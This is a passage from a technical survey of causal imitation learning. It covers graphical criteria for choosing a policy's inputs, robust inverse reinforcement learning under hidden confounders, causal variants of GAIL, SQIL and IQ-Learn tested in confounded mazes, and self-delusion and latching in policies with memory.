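Applying the π-backdoor criterion separately to each action can give the wrong answer, because cloning an early action changes the meaning of variables that come after it. Suppose a plant operator makes two adjustments, X₁ and X₂. A fault U, which is as likely as not, can be heard in the pump but is missing from the record. The equations, which fit one of Kumor and colleagues' diagrams, are:

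X₁ ← U

Z ← U

W ← X₁

X₂ ← W

Y ← ¬(X₂ ⊕ Z)

W is a flow reading that reflects the first adjustment. Z is a pressure reading that reveals the fault only after the first adjustment. The operator always earns 1. A clone has no information when it makes the first adjustment, so it chooses at random. For the second adjustment, W and Z both predict the operator's action perfectly, and both pass the criterion. A clone that uses W repeats its own random choice and earns 0.5, while a clone that uses Z earns 1.

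Testing each action separately would also wrongly reject this task, because the path X₁ ← U → Z → Y is open and the learner cannot observe Z in time to block it. The operator is imitable because a good second adjustment makes the first irrelevant.

An analyst can also make the opposite error and conclude that the demonstrator can be matched when it cannot. An older criterion, the sequential backdoor, shows when an analyst can compute the effect of a series of actions. Kumor and colleagues give a two-action example that satisfies this criterion, yet the demonstrator always earns 1 and no learner can earn more than 0.5. As in the front-door case, being able to compute a policy's value does not guarantee that some policy matches the demonstrator.

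Their own criterion, the sequential π-backdoor, starts with the last action and works backwards. For each action X_i, the engineer chooses a set **Z**_i from the variables recorded before it. The test for X_i uses a modified diagram in which the learner already controls every later action, so the arrows into each later X_j come only from **Z**_j. The action passes if either of these conditions holds:

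- **Z**_i blocks every path between X_i and Y after one deletes the arrows leaving X_i.
- X_i no longer has any influence on Y.

In the plant, choosing Z for the second adjustment removes the arrow from W to X₂. The first adjustment then affects only the flow reading, which affects nothing else, so the first adjustment meets the second condition. If the pressure reading arrived after both adjustments, no choice of sets would work.

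The backward order explains why the criterion is sufficient. Replacing the last action with its clone leaves the reward distribution unchanged and gives a new model with one fewer action to replace. The same argument then applies to the new model, and so on until every action has been replaced. Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is also necessary. Bareinboim and colleagues specify that this proof covers learners that may read everything recorded before each action.

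The number of possible combinations of sets grows exponentially, but Kumor and colleagues' algorithm, FindOX, finds a valid one in polynomial time if one exists. It collects the recorded variables that will stop influencing the reward once the learner is in control. In the plant, it starts with X₂, which the learner could clone from W. W influences the reward only through X₂, so FindOX adds W to the collection and considers X₁ as the input instead. X₁ influences the reward only through W, and its hidden link to Z is not a problem because Z is available before X₂, so FindOX adds X₁ too. The smallest set of recorded variables that separates the finished collection from everything else is Z, which is the right input for the second adjustment. If any action remains outside the collection, the demonstrator is not imitable.

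Kumor and colleagues tested the criterion on four diagrams, drawing 10,000 random models for each. The table gives the average gap, in per cent, between the demonstrator's mean reward and the clone's.

| Situation | Sequential criterion | Each action separately | Only the demonstrator's recorded inputs | All recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z is misleading | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
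| Z is needed, though the demonstrator does not use it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Z arrives after the first action | 0.04 | Judged not imitable | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| No match is possible | Judged not imitable | Judged not imitable | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Neither of the two common rules for choosing inputs works in every case. In randomly generated models, however, every gap between imitator and demonstrator was below 0.3%, even where no match is possible, because such models rarely resemble the worst case. The gaps were larger in a model that Kumor and colleagues designed to be difficult and filled with highway driving data. In that model, only the sequential criterion came close to the demonstrator's reward.

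The calculation is slow for long tasks. Tagor and colleagues needed 4.1 hours to find the sets for a task of 2,000 steps, so they restrict the search to a sliding window of recent steps.

### Hidden inputs that matter only in some contexts

An ordinary diagram contains an arrow if one variable ever affects another, so relying on it can lead us to conclude that a demonstrator can't be matched even in contexts where matching is possible. Jamshidi and colleagues consider a driver whose speed depends on a speed limit that the record omits. In heavy traffic, the driver can't go fast enough for the limit to matter, so Jamshidi and colleagues label the arrow from the speed limit to the driver's action as absent in that context. The labeled diagram shows that a learner can match the driver in heavy traffic, though not on an open road.

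If nothing affects the context variables except other context variables, the demonstrator is imitable overall exactly when the π-backdoor criterion holds in every context. The driver therefore still fails, but the analysis shows in which contexts a clone would be safe, which is useful if a human can take over in the others. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding imitability with such labels is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In their random diagrams, though, labels based on only three context variables noticeably increased the share of imitable cases.

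Contexts can also supply missing probabilities. Suppose a company normally sets prices according to demand, which is unrecorded, but ignores demand in a recession because it has few customers at any price. The analyst can then learn from recession data how price affects sales, and use sales as a surrogate for profit. In a simulation of a more general version of this example, the demonstrator earned 1.367 on average, a policy built this way earned 1.358, and two simple clones earned 1.194 and 1.193.

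### What a wrong arrow does

All these methods assume that the diagram is correct, and engineers can rarely be sure of that. Kumor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it unavoidable, because drawing conclusions about unrecorded variables requires some knowledge from outside the recorded data.

A single arrow in the diagram can change whether the demonstrator can be matched. The next table shows this for the highway diagram with the car on the left. Z again stands for the recorded positions and speeds, and W for the left-hand car's braking.

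| Diagram | Does Z pass? | Do Z and W pass together? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Zhang and colleagues draw it | Yes | No | Imitable |
| Add an arrow from tail light to reward | No | No | Not imitable |
| Remove the arrow from weather to W | Yes | Yes | Imitable |
| Add an arrow from W to the driver's action | No | No | Not imitable |
| Add that arrow and remove the one from tail light to W | No | Yes | Imitable |

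Leaving out a real arrow is the dangerous mistake. An engineer who overlooks the arrow from tail light to reward will expect the policy to match the demonstrator, but may get one that performs no better than chance. An engineer who overlooks the arrow from weather to W will still judge correctly whether the demonstrator can be matched, but will mistake a harmful input for a safe one.

Tagor and colleagues calculate the harm from this kind of mistake in a simple choice between two routes. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, and the sheltered one succeeds three times in four. The demonstrator takes whichever route it is facing, and the learner has a compass that the wind deflects. If the engineer omits the arrow from wind to compass, the compass passes the test. The engineer would then probably include the compass, because it helps to predict the demonstrator's action.

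| Policy | Success when the wind blows 25% of the time, as in training | Success when it blows 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone without the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone with the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Clone with the compass, always taking the likelier action | 0.688 | 0.396 |

In the training conditions, the loss is small enough to mistake for noise.

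Diagrams also don't show how strong each influence is. Tagor and colleagues varied how far the wind deflected the compass in their medium maze. Clones that used the compass succeeded in 47.7% of attempts at 15% of the full deflection, 30.6% at 50%, and none at 85%. Clones that ignored it succeeded in about 80% of attempts at every level. At 15%, though, one of the other learning methods did slightly better with the compass than without it (80.5% against 76.6%). Omitting an arrow may therefore do little or no harm if the influence is weak, but it can lead to complete failure if the influence is strong.

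More data of the same kind often cannot settle the doubt. For example, the arrow from tail light to reward connects two variables that drone footage doesn't record, so no amount of footage could show whether the arrow exists.

### Checking several plausible diagrams

An engineer who is unsure whether some arrows belong in the diagram can start by drawing all of them. Deleting an arrow never opens a blocked path, so a set of inputs that passes on the fullest diagram also passes on every diagram made by removing arrows from it. The same holds for the sequential criterion, as long as the order of the variables and the chosen sets stay the same. If an arrow's direction is in doubt, the engineer needs a separate diagram for each direction, although the order of events usually determines which is right.

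The diagram with every uncertain arrow included will often fail, since each added arrow can open another path. The next step is to test the plausible diagrams one at a time. Ten uncertain arrows give 1,024 combinations, which is manageable for a single action because each combination needs only one test.

Even if the demonstrator is imitable under every diagram, an engineer who cannot tell which diagram is right needs one set of inputs that works under all of them. The first and last rows of the highway table are both imitable, but the learner must ignore W in the first and read it in the last, so no set of inputs is safe under both.

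Comparing the verdicts also shows which doubts are worth settling. The first and fourth rows differ only in whether the driver responds to the car on the left. An experimenter could test this by hiding the car in some simulated scenes, as with the tail light earlier. If drivers behave differently when the car is hidden, the first row is wrong and cloning from Z alone is no longer guaranteed to match them.

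## Learning a reward from confounded demonstrations

A policy cloned using the right inputs only matches the demonstrator, whereas inverse reinforcement learning may do better. But more than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour, and a hidden input can also distort the learner's estimate of the reward its own actions would produce.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

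Suppose a driver always takes the motorway instead of the road through town. The driver may want to save time or to avoid pedestrians, and the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well. The difference matters only when conditions change. If roadworks make the motorway slower than the town road, the best route depends on which reward is correct.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the data the feasible set. Let J(π; r) be the expected total reward of policy π under reward r. For a demonstrator whose policy π_E is assumed to be optimal, the feasible set is

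{ r : J(π_E; r) = max_π J(π; r) }

A reward of zero everywhere belongs to this set, because it makes every policy optimal. Lazzati and Metelli write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and plan as if it were the true reward. They propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over the set is smallest. That loss depends on how the reward will be used. Reproducing the driver's results on the same roads requires little knowledge of the reward, while planning for changed roads requires much more. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too large, the demonstrations don't contain enough information for the purpose, and the engineer needs another kind of evidence, such as the driver's stated preference between two routes.

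### Planning for the worst candidate reward

Bareinboim and colleagues apply the same worst-case reasoning to imitation. Let Y be a recorded outcome, such as the distance to the car in front, and let R(Y) be an unknown reward from a known family ℛ. The learner solves

ν* = min_π max_{R ∈ ℛ} ( E[R(Y)] − E_π[R(Y)] )

The first expectation is the demonstrator's reward and the second is the learner's. The inner step finds the reward under which the learner trails the demonstrator by the most, and the outer step chooses the policy that minimizes this gap. If ν* is zero or negative, the policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the family, so the learner does not need to identify the true one.

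Whether the learner can do better depends on what the family excludes. The driver in the earlier example accelerates in 90% of cases and earns αY, where Y equals the action. If α could be positive or negative, any other frequency would earn less than the driver for some α, so the solution is to accelerate in 90% of cases, as the clone does. If the analyst knows that α is positive, the solution is to accelerate every time, which earns α instead of 0.9α.

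*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a recorded input Z, where X = 1 if the driver accelerates and 0 otherwise. The reward is X ⊕ Z, so a driver who chooses X at random earns 0.5 on average, as does a policy that clones the driver. The learner knows only that the expected reward has the form αx + βz − γxz, with 0 < α < γ. For any such reward, accelerating raises the expected reward by α when Z = 0 and lowers it by γ − α when Z = 1. The learner therefore chooses X = ¬Z and earns 1, without learning the values of α, β and γ.

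### How a hidden input corrupts the comparison

These calculations assume the learner can predict E_π[R(Y)] from the record. Bareinboim and colleagues show what happens when it can't, using a simpler version of the tail-light example. The car in front brakes (U = 1) half the time, the driver follows X ← ¬U, and the outcome is Y ← X ⊕ U. The reward is αY with α known to be positive, so the driver always earns α. The record contains X and Y but not U.

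Standard inverse reinforcement learning estimates each action's result from the recorded outcomes. Both E[Y | X = 0] and E[Y | X = 1] equal 1, because the driver always chose the action that suited the light. The method therefore predicts that every policy earns α, computes a gap of zero for all of them, and may return "always accelerate". When deployed, that policy earns 0.5α, as would any other policy that cannot observe the light.

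Every reward in the family ranks the outcomes correctly, so the error lies in the predicted consequences of the learner's actions. The policy is no worse than a clone, but it comes with a false assurance that it matches the driver. Recording more inputs does not necessarily help. Ruan and colleagues construct a similar case in which the driver hears a car horn and the learner sees a related variable Z, and the learner still earns 0.5 while the driver earns 1.

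### Conditions that restore the guarantee

Inverse reinforcement learning compares many policies that the demonstrator never followed, so it needs to predict the value of each one, whereas cloning needs a guarantee about only the clone. Ruan and colleagues prove that these predictions are possible when the learner's inputs satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion and are minimal, meaning that removing any input would violate the criterion.

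Write x for the actions that affect the reward, z for the inputs to those actions, and r(x, z) for the expected reward given both. An occupancy measure gives the probability of each combination of x and z. The demonstrator's, ρ(x, z), is simply P(x, z), and the learner's is

ρ_π(x, z) = Π_i P(z_i | earlier actions and inputs) · π_i(x_i | z_i)

The problem then becomes

ν* = min_π max_r Σ_x,z r(x, z) · ( ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z) )

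The analyst can get every probability in these formulas from the record, and needs to add only a family of candidate rewards. If the diagram is right and the family contains the true reward, the solution is never worse than the demonstrator, because one of the available policies, the clone on the same inputs, has a gap of zero under every candidate.

Minimality matters because an input that is harmless for a clone can make other policies impossible to evaluate. In one of Ruan and colleagues' diagrams, a reading Z₁ precedes the first action and a reading Z₂ precedes the second. A clone can safely use both. But hidden variables link the second action to Z₂, Z₂ to Z₁, and Z₁ to the reward, so conditioning on both opens a path from the second action to the reward. Dropping Z₁ closes the path, and the value of every remaining policy can then be computed. An engineer can find a minimal set by starting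 with any set that passes and removing inputs until none can be removed without the set failing.

Ruan and colleagues also cover diagrams that fail the criterion but would let an analyst compute every policy's value if the reward were recorded. The front-door diagram, in which the action influences the reward only through W, is one of these. Its occupancy measure is

ρ_π(x, w) = P(x) · Σ_x′ P(w | x′) · π(x′)

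Here the diagram alone doesn't guarantee a match. The analyst has to solve the problem and check that ν* is not positive.

The earlier front-door example shows how knowing the reward's form can help an analyst find a good policy where cloning fails. With U_X equal to 1 in 70% of cases, the demonstrator earns 0.66 and a clone of the action frequencies earns about 0.60. Suppose the reward S is not recorded, but the analyst knows that W = 0 is at least as good on average as W = 1, whichever action the demonstrator took. Always choosing X = 0 produces W = 0 in 90% of cases, at least as often as either of the demonstrator's actions did. This policy must therefore earn at least as much as the demonstrator on average, and it earns 0.82.

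This knowledge must be correct. If U_X always equals 1, W = 1 is better whenever the demonstrator chose X = 1. An analyst who assumed otherwise would obtain the same policy and apparent guarantee, but the learner would earn 0.82 and the demonstrator 0.90.

Ruan and colleagues tested the approach on drone recordings of highway driving, with a reward function they made up. Their learner used the fact that the expected reward was monotone, and it outperformed the recorded drivers. Cloning with the right inputs matched the drivers, while cloning and inverse reinforcement learning that didn't use the diagram did worse. The result supports the theory but doesn't show that anyone could confidently state such a property of a real driver's reward.

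### Causal GAIL

The choice of reward family determines which algorithm can solve the problem. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, the problem is a matrix game that standard methods can solve. If the reward may take almost any form, Ruan and colleagues use a causal version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It replaces the search over rewards with a discriminator D, a classifier that estimates the probability that a pair (z, x) came from the demonstrator:

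min_π max_D E[log D(z, x)] + E_π[log(1 − D(z, x))]

Training alternates between improving the discriminator on a mixture of demonstrated and learner-generated pairs, and updating the policy so that the discriminator classifies more of the learner's pairs as the demonstrator's. When the discriminator can do no better than chance, the two occupancy measures are equal, and every reward that depends on z and x has the same expected value under both. With no restriction on the reward, training therefore aims to match the demonstrator, not exceed it. Unlike ordinary GAIL, the causal version restricts z to inputs that pass the graphical test.

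Matching occupancy addresses compounding error because the discriminator can penalise a policy for drifting into states the demonstrator never visited. But Tagor and colleagues found that Causal GAIL scales badly. In a long maze, the discriminator can't give useful feedback on the later corridors until the learner has reached them by exploring, and each update uses only recent attempts.

### Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn

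Tagor and colleagues therefore adapt two methods that store and reuse past experience. Both train a critic, Q(z, x), which estimates the long-run value of taking action x given inputs z. Causal SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) doesn't infer a reward at all. It works as follows:

1. Convert the demonstrations into the permitted inputs z, and label every demonstrated step with a reward of 1.
2. Let the learner act, and label each of its own steps with a reward of 0.
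3. Draw a training batch, half from the demonstrations and half from the learner's steps.
4. Move the critic's estimate for each step towards the target y = r + γ · ( Q(z′, x′) − η · log π(x′ | z′) ).
5. Adjust the policy to favour actions with high Q while keeping some randomness, then return to step 2.

In the target, r is the label, z′ is the next set of inputs and x′ is an action drawn from the policy for those inputs. The discount γ, here 0.99, gives later rewards slightly less weight, and η sets the weight given to randomness. To avoid overestimates, the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower value in the target. Each target includes the value of the next step, so credit passes backwards from demonstrated states to the actions that lead to them, and a learner that has drifted away from those states can learn to return.

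Causal IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) has no fixed labels. It recovers a reward from the critic itself:

r̂(z, x) = Q(z, x) − γ · V(z′)

where V(z′) is the average of Q(z′, x′) − η · log π(x′ | z′) over the policy's actions. The critic then minimises

−E_demonstrations[r̂] + ½ · E_all steps[r̂²]

The first term raises the implied reward of demonstrated steps, and the second stops rewards from growing without limit. The policy update is the same as in Causal SQIL.

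The only causal component of both algorithms is the choice of inputs. Neither uses knowledge of the reward's form, so neither has the theoretical means described above of exceeding the demonstrator. Both also need to act during training, for two million steps in these experiments, so a simulator is essential where mistakes are dangerous.

### Restricting the inputs to a sliding window

The sliding window that Tagor and colleagues use for long tasks also keeps the number of inputs from growing with every step. They run Kumor and colleagues' FindOX algorithm on a diagram covering only k + 1 steps, so the calculation takes seconds. They then apply the resulting pattern of inputs at every step of the full task, discarding anything more than k steps old.

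Tagor and colleagues prove that the shortcut gives valid inputs if the causal structure is the same at every step and influences reach back no more than k steps. For the second condition, the March 2026 version of their paper limited only the length of individual arrows. The July version gives a counterexample in which every arrow spans one step but the learner must still read an action from two steps back, because chains of hidden common causes carry influence further than any single arrow. The revised condition therefore limits how far back these chains, and the direct causes of the variables in them, can extend.

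Persistent hidden goals and slowly drifting conditions both violate this assumption. In tests on a large maze, history windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best. Most methods did noticeably worse with no history. At 100 steps, the two Q-learning methods' performance collapsed because they had too many inputs, but cloning's did not.

### Results in the confounded mazes

The experiments used two simulated robots, each in a medium and a large maze. The ant-like robot with the wind-deflected compass has eight controllable joints, and the humanoid has 21. The humanoid's demonstrator observed the velocity of the robot's centre of mass, while the learner instead had a ground-vibration sensor that hidden tremors disturbed. The demonstrators were trained policies rather than people, and they could not observe the wind or tremors either.

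Tagor and colleagues compared four algorithms, each with and without the misleading sensor, and changed the distribution of wind or tremors before the final test. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal.

| Method | Ant, medium | Ant, large | Humanoid, medium | Humanoid, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Causal cloning | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
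| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Cloning with all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GAIL with all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQIL with all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn with all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In the ant experiments, no method that used the compass reached the goal when the wind differed from training, although these methods had done about as well as the causal ones under the training wind. Among the causal methods, the two based on Q-learning held up best as the maze grew. Causal GAIL fell from 74.1% to 7.3% and typically got through only the first two-thirds of the large maze.

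The humanoid results are weaker evidence. Tagor and colleagues suggest that tremors mislead the learner less than wind does, and the gap between causal and ordinary cloning is correspondingly smaller. In the large maze, the demonstrator rarely succeeded and each learner had only 100 test attempts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Causal IQ-Learn's 3.0% may still reflect a real weakness, since methods that derive values from demonstrations depend on good ones.

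Causal SQIL beat the demonstrator in the medium ant maze, and Causal IQ-Learn beat it in the large one, each by only about three percentage points. Neither method was given any information about the reward's form, so Tagor and colleagues' explanation is more likely, that training under varied winds made the learners slightly more robust than the demonstrator.

A more powerful algorithm does not make up for the wrong inputs and can even make them more harmful. When Tagor and colleagues set the compass deflection to half strength in the medium maze, SQIL and IQ-Learn with the compass never succeeded, while ordinary cloning sometimes did and ordinary GAIL succeeded in 40.0% of attempts. A probable reason is that Q-learning carries the false association from one step to the next through its value estimates.

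The guarantee that the graphical conditions provide does not apply to any of these success rates, because the ant-like robot's hidden orientation violates those conditions even without the compass. The orientation also persists from step to step, linking actions far apart in time, which seems to violate the window's second assumption. The causal methods work in these mazes because position, joint angles and velocities happen to contain enough information for navigation. An engineer would have to test whether the same is true of another task.

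## Policies with memory that take their own actions as evidence

A hidden input that stays the same throughout an episode affects what happens in it, so a policy with memory should be able to infer the input and then act as the demonstrator would. But memory can also make a policy worse. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) imagine drivers who slow down because a forecast warned them of ice that isn't visible. A self-driving car trained on their records could learn to detect ice from how the car handles, but the drivers' speed is an easier clue, because those who know about ice go slowly. A car that relies on this clue could infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

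*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion. The policy had no information about the ice when it set the car's speed, but it treats that speed as the choice of a driver who knew about the ice.

### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box, but the record contains only which box was opened and what was inside. Someone watching the demonstrator open box 1 can correctly predict a prize, because the choice reveals the arrangement.

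Suppose a learner uses the same record to choose a box. The demonstrator opened each box half the time, so the learner picks one at random. In the record, an opened box always contains the prize, so the learner's model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the true probability is 1/2.

Let θ be the hidden arrangement, or context, a the action and o the outcome. The posterior is the probability of each context given the evidence so far. If the demonstrator chose the action, Bayes' rule gives

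P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

If the learner chose it, the demonstrator's rule P(a | θ) no longer applies. The learner's own rule Q(a) replaces it, and because the learner can't see θ, Q(a) is the same for every θ and cancels out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The action still appears in the last factor, because the learner needs to know which box it opened to interpret what it found. But the learner no longer treats the choice itself as evidence.

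Over a longer episode, with s for the state and π_E for the demonstrator's policy, the two posteriors become

p_cond(θ) ∝ P(θ) · Π_t P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t, θ) · π_E(a_t | s_t, θ)

p_int(θ) ∝ P(θ) · Π_t P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t, θ)

The conditional policy averages the demonstrator's policy over the first posterior, and the interventional policy averages it over the second. Following the interventional policy is equivalent to drawing a context from the second posterior and doing what the demonstrator would do in that context.

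### A five-armed bandit

Vuorio and colleagues use a bandit problem from Ortega and colleagues to show how much the two policies can differ. There are five arms, like the levers of five slot machines, and one of them is the correct arm for the whole episode. The correct arm gives a reward with probability 3/4, and each of the others does so with probability 1/4. The demonstrator knows which arm is correct and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. The learner sees only which arms the demonstrator pulled and the resulting rewards.

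Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 and wins nothing. Before the pull, the probability that arm 1 is right was 1/5. Afterwards, it is

treating the pull as evidence: (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

treating the pull as an intervention: 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

Under the first calculation, a failure makes arm 1 look better. The table extends the calculation to repeated failures on the same arm and gives the probability that each policy pulls that arm again.

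| Failures in a row | Probability the arm is right (conditional) | Probability the arm is right (interventional) | Next pull is the same arm (conditional) | Next pull is the same arm (interventional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Ortega and colleagues report three simulated runs of 20 pulls for each policy. In one run, the conditional policy pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although only five of those pulls were rewarded. In another, it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it happened to settle on the right one. The interventional policy tried more arms early on, and in all three runs at least four of its last five pulls were on the right arm.

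Better training does not prevent this. In the demonstrator's records, past actions are evidence about the context, so the conditional policy is the best possible predictor of the demonstrator's next action. Vuorio and colleagues used plain cloning to train a recurrent network, which has a memory, on an unlimited supply of bandit demonstrations. The network learned almost exactly the conditional policy, and it did much worse than the demonstrator when it chose its own actions.

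### When a false conclusion sustains itself

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call the resulting repetition latching. They studied a similar bandit in which the learner gets feedback on whether each pull was correct, and varied how often the demonstrator pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback is wrong. They ran each setting for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials. The interventional policy matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information. The conditional policy matched the demonstrator in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary (a phase transition) between them. Where it failed, it could repeat its first, random choice indefinitely and so be right in only one episode out of five.

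In the five-armed example, the demonstrator is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is right as when it is wrong, so each time the policy pulls an arm, it multiplies the odds that the arm is right by 6. A failure is three times as likely on a wrong arm, so it divides those odds by 3. Even a failed pull therefore strengthens a false conclusion. If a failure divided the odds by more than 6, the feedback would eventually correct the policy. When the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, the policy can latch if more than one in seven pieces of feedback is wrong. When the demonstrator is right 90% of the time, that threshold falls to one in 37. More reliable demonstrators therefore make latching more likely, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that the conditional policy tolerated noisier feedback when the demonstrator made more mistakes.

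The same comparison applies outside bandits. Vuorio and colleagues expect the most delusion when the demonstrator is consistent and the environment is noisy, or when the context always affects the demonstrator's behaviour but only occasionally affects what happens next. Driving on icy roads fits the second case, because careful drivers slow down for the whole journey but may reach a slippery patch only once.

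Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained on its own attempts can match the demonstrator's average reward in the long run if two conditions hold. The first is identifiability, which means that a long enough history contains what the learner needs to know about the context, whichever policy is acting. In their bandit, this fails only when exactly half the feedback is wrong. The second is recoverability, measured by a constant H, the most reward the demonstrator can lose in recovering from any single mistake. For DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the learner's own attempts, the long-run average gap in reward is at most H times the remaining error in matching the demonstrator's choices. The bound for cloning instead adds up the errors from every step, including the earliest, and they construct problems in which a clone never makes up for its early mistakes.

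These results concern averages over an infinitely long episode, so the effect of mistakes made while the learner is still inferring the context shrinks to zero. This is acceptable for a bandit, but a car has to handle the first icy bend safely. It also can't recover from a crash, so the guarantee offers little protection against the most serious failures.

Swamy and colleagues also tested two tasks with simulated running robots. In one, the demonstrator knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running above or below it. In the other, the learner found out the target speed only at step 200. In both tasks, giving a clone the last five steps of history lowered its reward. The same history caused no sharp drop in reward for DAgger and eventually helped it predict the demonstrator's actions. These tests are weaker evidence than the bandit because each method had only four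 runs and limited data could also explain the clones' lower reward. Vuorio and colleagues avoided the data limit by generating unlimited demonstrations for three control tasks with hidden contexts. Clones with memory still did far worse than clones that were told the context.

### Inertia and copying in driving and robotics

Engineers had seen similar behaviour in driving policies before anyone described it as delusion. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes policies trained to imitate a programmed driver in a simulated town, using camera images and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped the next moment, and the policies learned to stay stopped too. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted the episodes that failed because the car made no attempt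 to accelerate for at least eight seconds before time ran out, and found that the share rose with the amount of training data. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In a new town with new weather, this extra training raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every recorded action correctly except the one when the light turns green, but on the road it would never set off. They expect this copycat problem when a demonstrator's successive actions are similar and the policy can infer the previous action from its observation history. In six simulated control tasks, they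 found that the cloned policies' next actions were easier to predict from their past actions than the demonstrators' were, and some policies trained to make a robot run never started moving.

Copying can occur without a hidden context. *WhatIf* (2026) shows that missing observations cause confounding only if information outside the recorded history also influenced the demonstrator's choice. In Wen and colleagues' tasks, only the demonstrators could observe velocities, but the learners could largely infer them from two successive positions. Most of the copying there probably comes from limited data and from feedback of the learner's own actions, as Spencer and colleagues argued about causal confusion. The ice forecast is different because a recording of the journey so far need not contain it.

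Not all recent robot policies copy their past actions. Many are diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well each action could be predicted from the one before. Older regression policies, which output a single best guess, were more predictable than the demonstrators. For diffusion policies, the measure was 10 to 100 times lower than for the demonstrators, so these policies were making too little use of their past actions. Torne and colleagues therefore trained them to predict past actions along with future ones, which tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories.

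In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that this remedy worked only on some tasks. They argue that the underlying problem is coverage, because possible histories multiply with every step and demonstrations contain only a few of them. In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so it needed to track how many buttons it had pressed. Training the network to report that number improved its accuracy on new demonstrations. But on the policy's own attempts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of passwords entered correctly fell from 56% to 19%. Replacing the full history with a few key frames, such as the moments when a button was pressed, worked better. Clumsy and smooth attempts then looked alike to the policy.

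More data can also help. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained almost 200 policies and found that long histories did little harm when the network design was suitable and there were enough demonstrations. In tasks where the robot had to return a block to its starting place, policies that could push or grasp the block usually remembered the place too. These results are consistent with a coverage problem, which more varied data can solve, but they don't show that more data would help with a hidden context.

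*MOON* (2026) reports the clearest test of how a policy's history affects a robot after it has made a mistake. It ran four navigation policies that followed written directions through simulated buildings, and erased each policy's visual history at chosen moments.

| Moment | Success with history kept | Success with history erased |
|---|---|---|
| On the right route | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| Just after leaving it | 13.7% | 28.6% |

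After leaving the route, policies that had just moved forward kept going without turning 48% of the time, compared with 2% for a planner that knew the shortest path. Erasing the history reduced this to 11%, but replacing it with a history from a different building was nearly as harmful as keeping the original. A false inference about the context should depend on what the history contains, so these policies seem to have a cruder tendency to keep going whenever the history is long.

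### Asking the demonstrator

DAgger prevents self-delusion by training on histories in which the learner chose its actions without knowing the context, with labels from a demonstrator who knows it. Past actions in these histories carry no information about the context beyond what their results reveal, so a learner that fits the labels well approaches the interventional policy.

Ortega and colleagues describe a method similar to DAgger called counterfactual teaching. At each step the learner assigns a probability to every action and samples one to carry out. The demonstrator then reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the learner for having given that action low probability. The episode continues from the learner's action. When the context is hidden, the demonstrator's labels remain necessary however much data and capacity the learner has, whereas ordinary DAgger becomes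 less useful as the learner's predictions improve.

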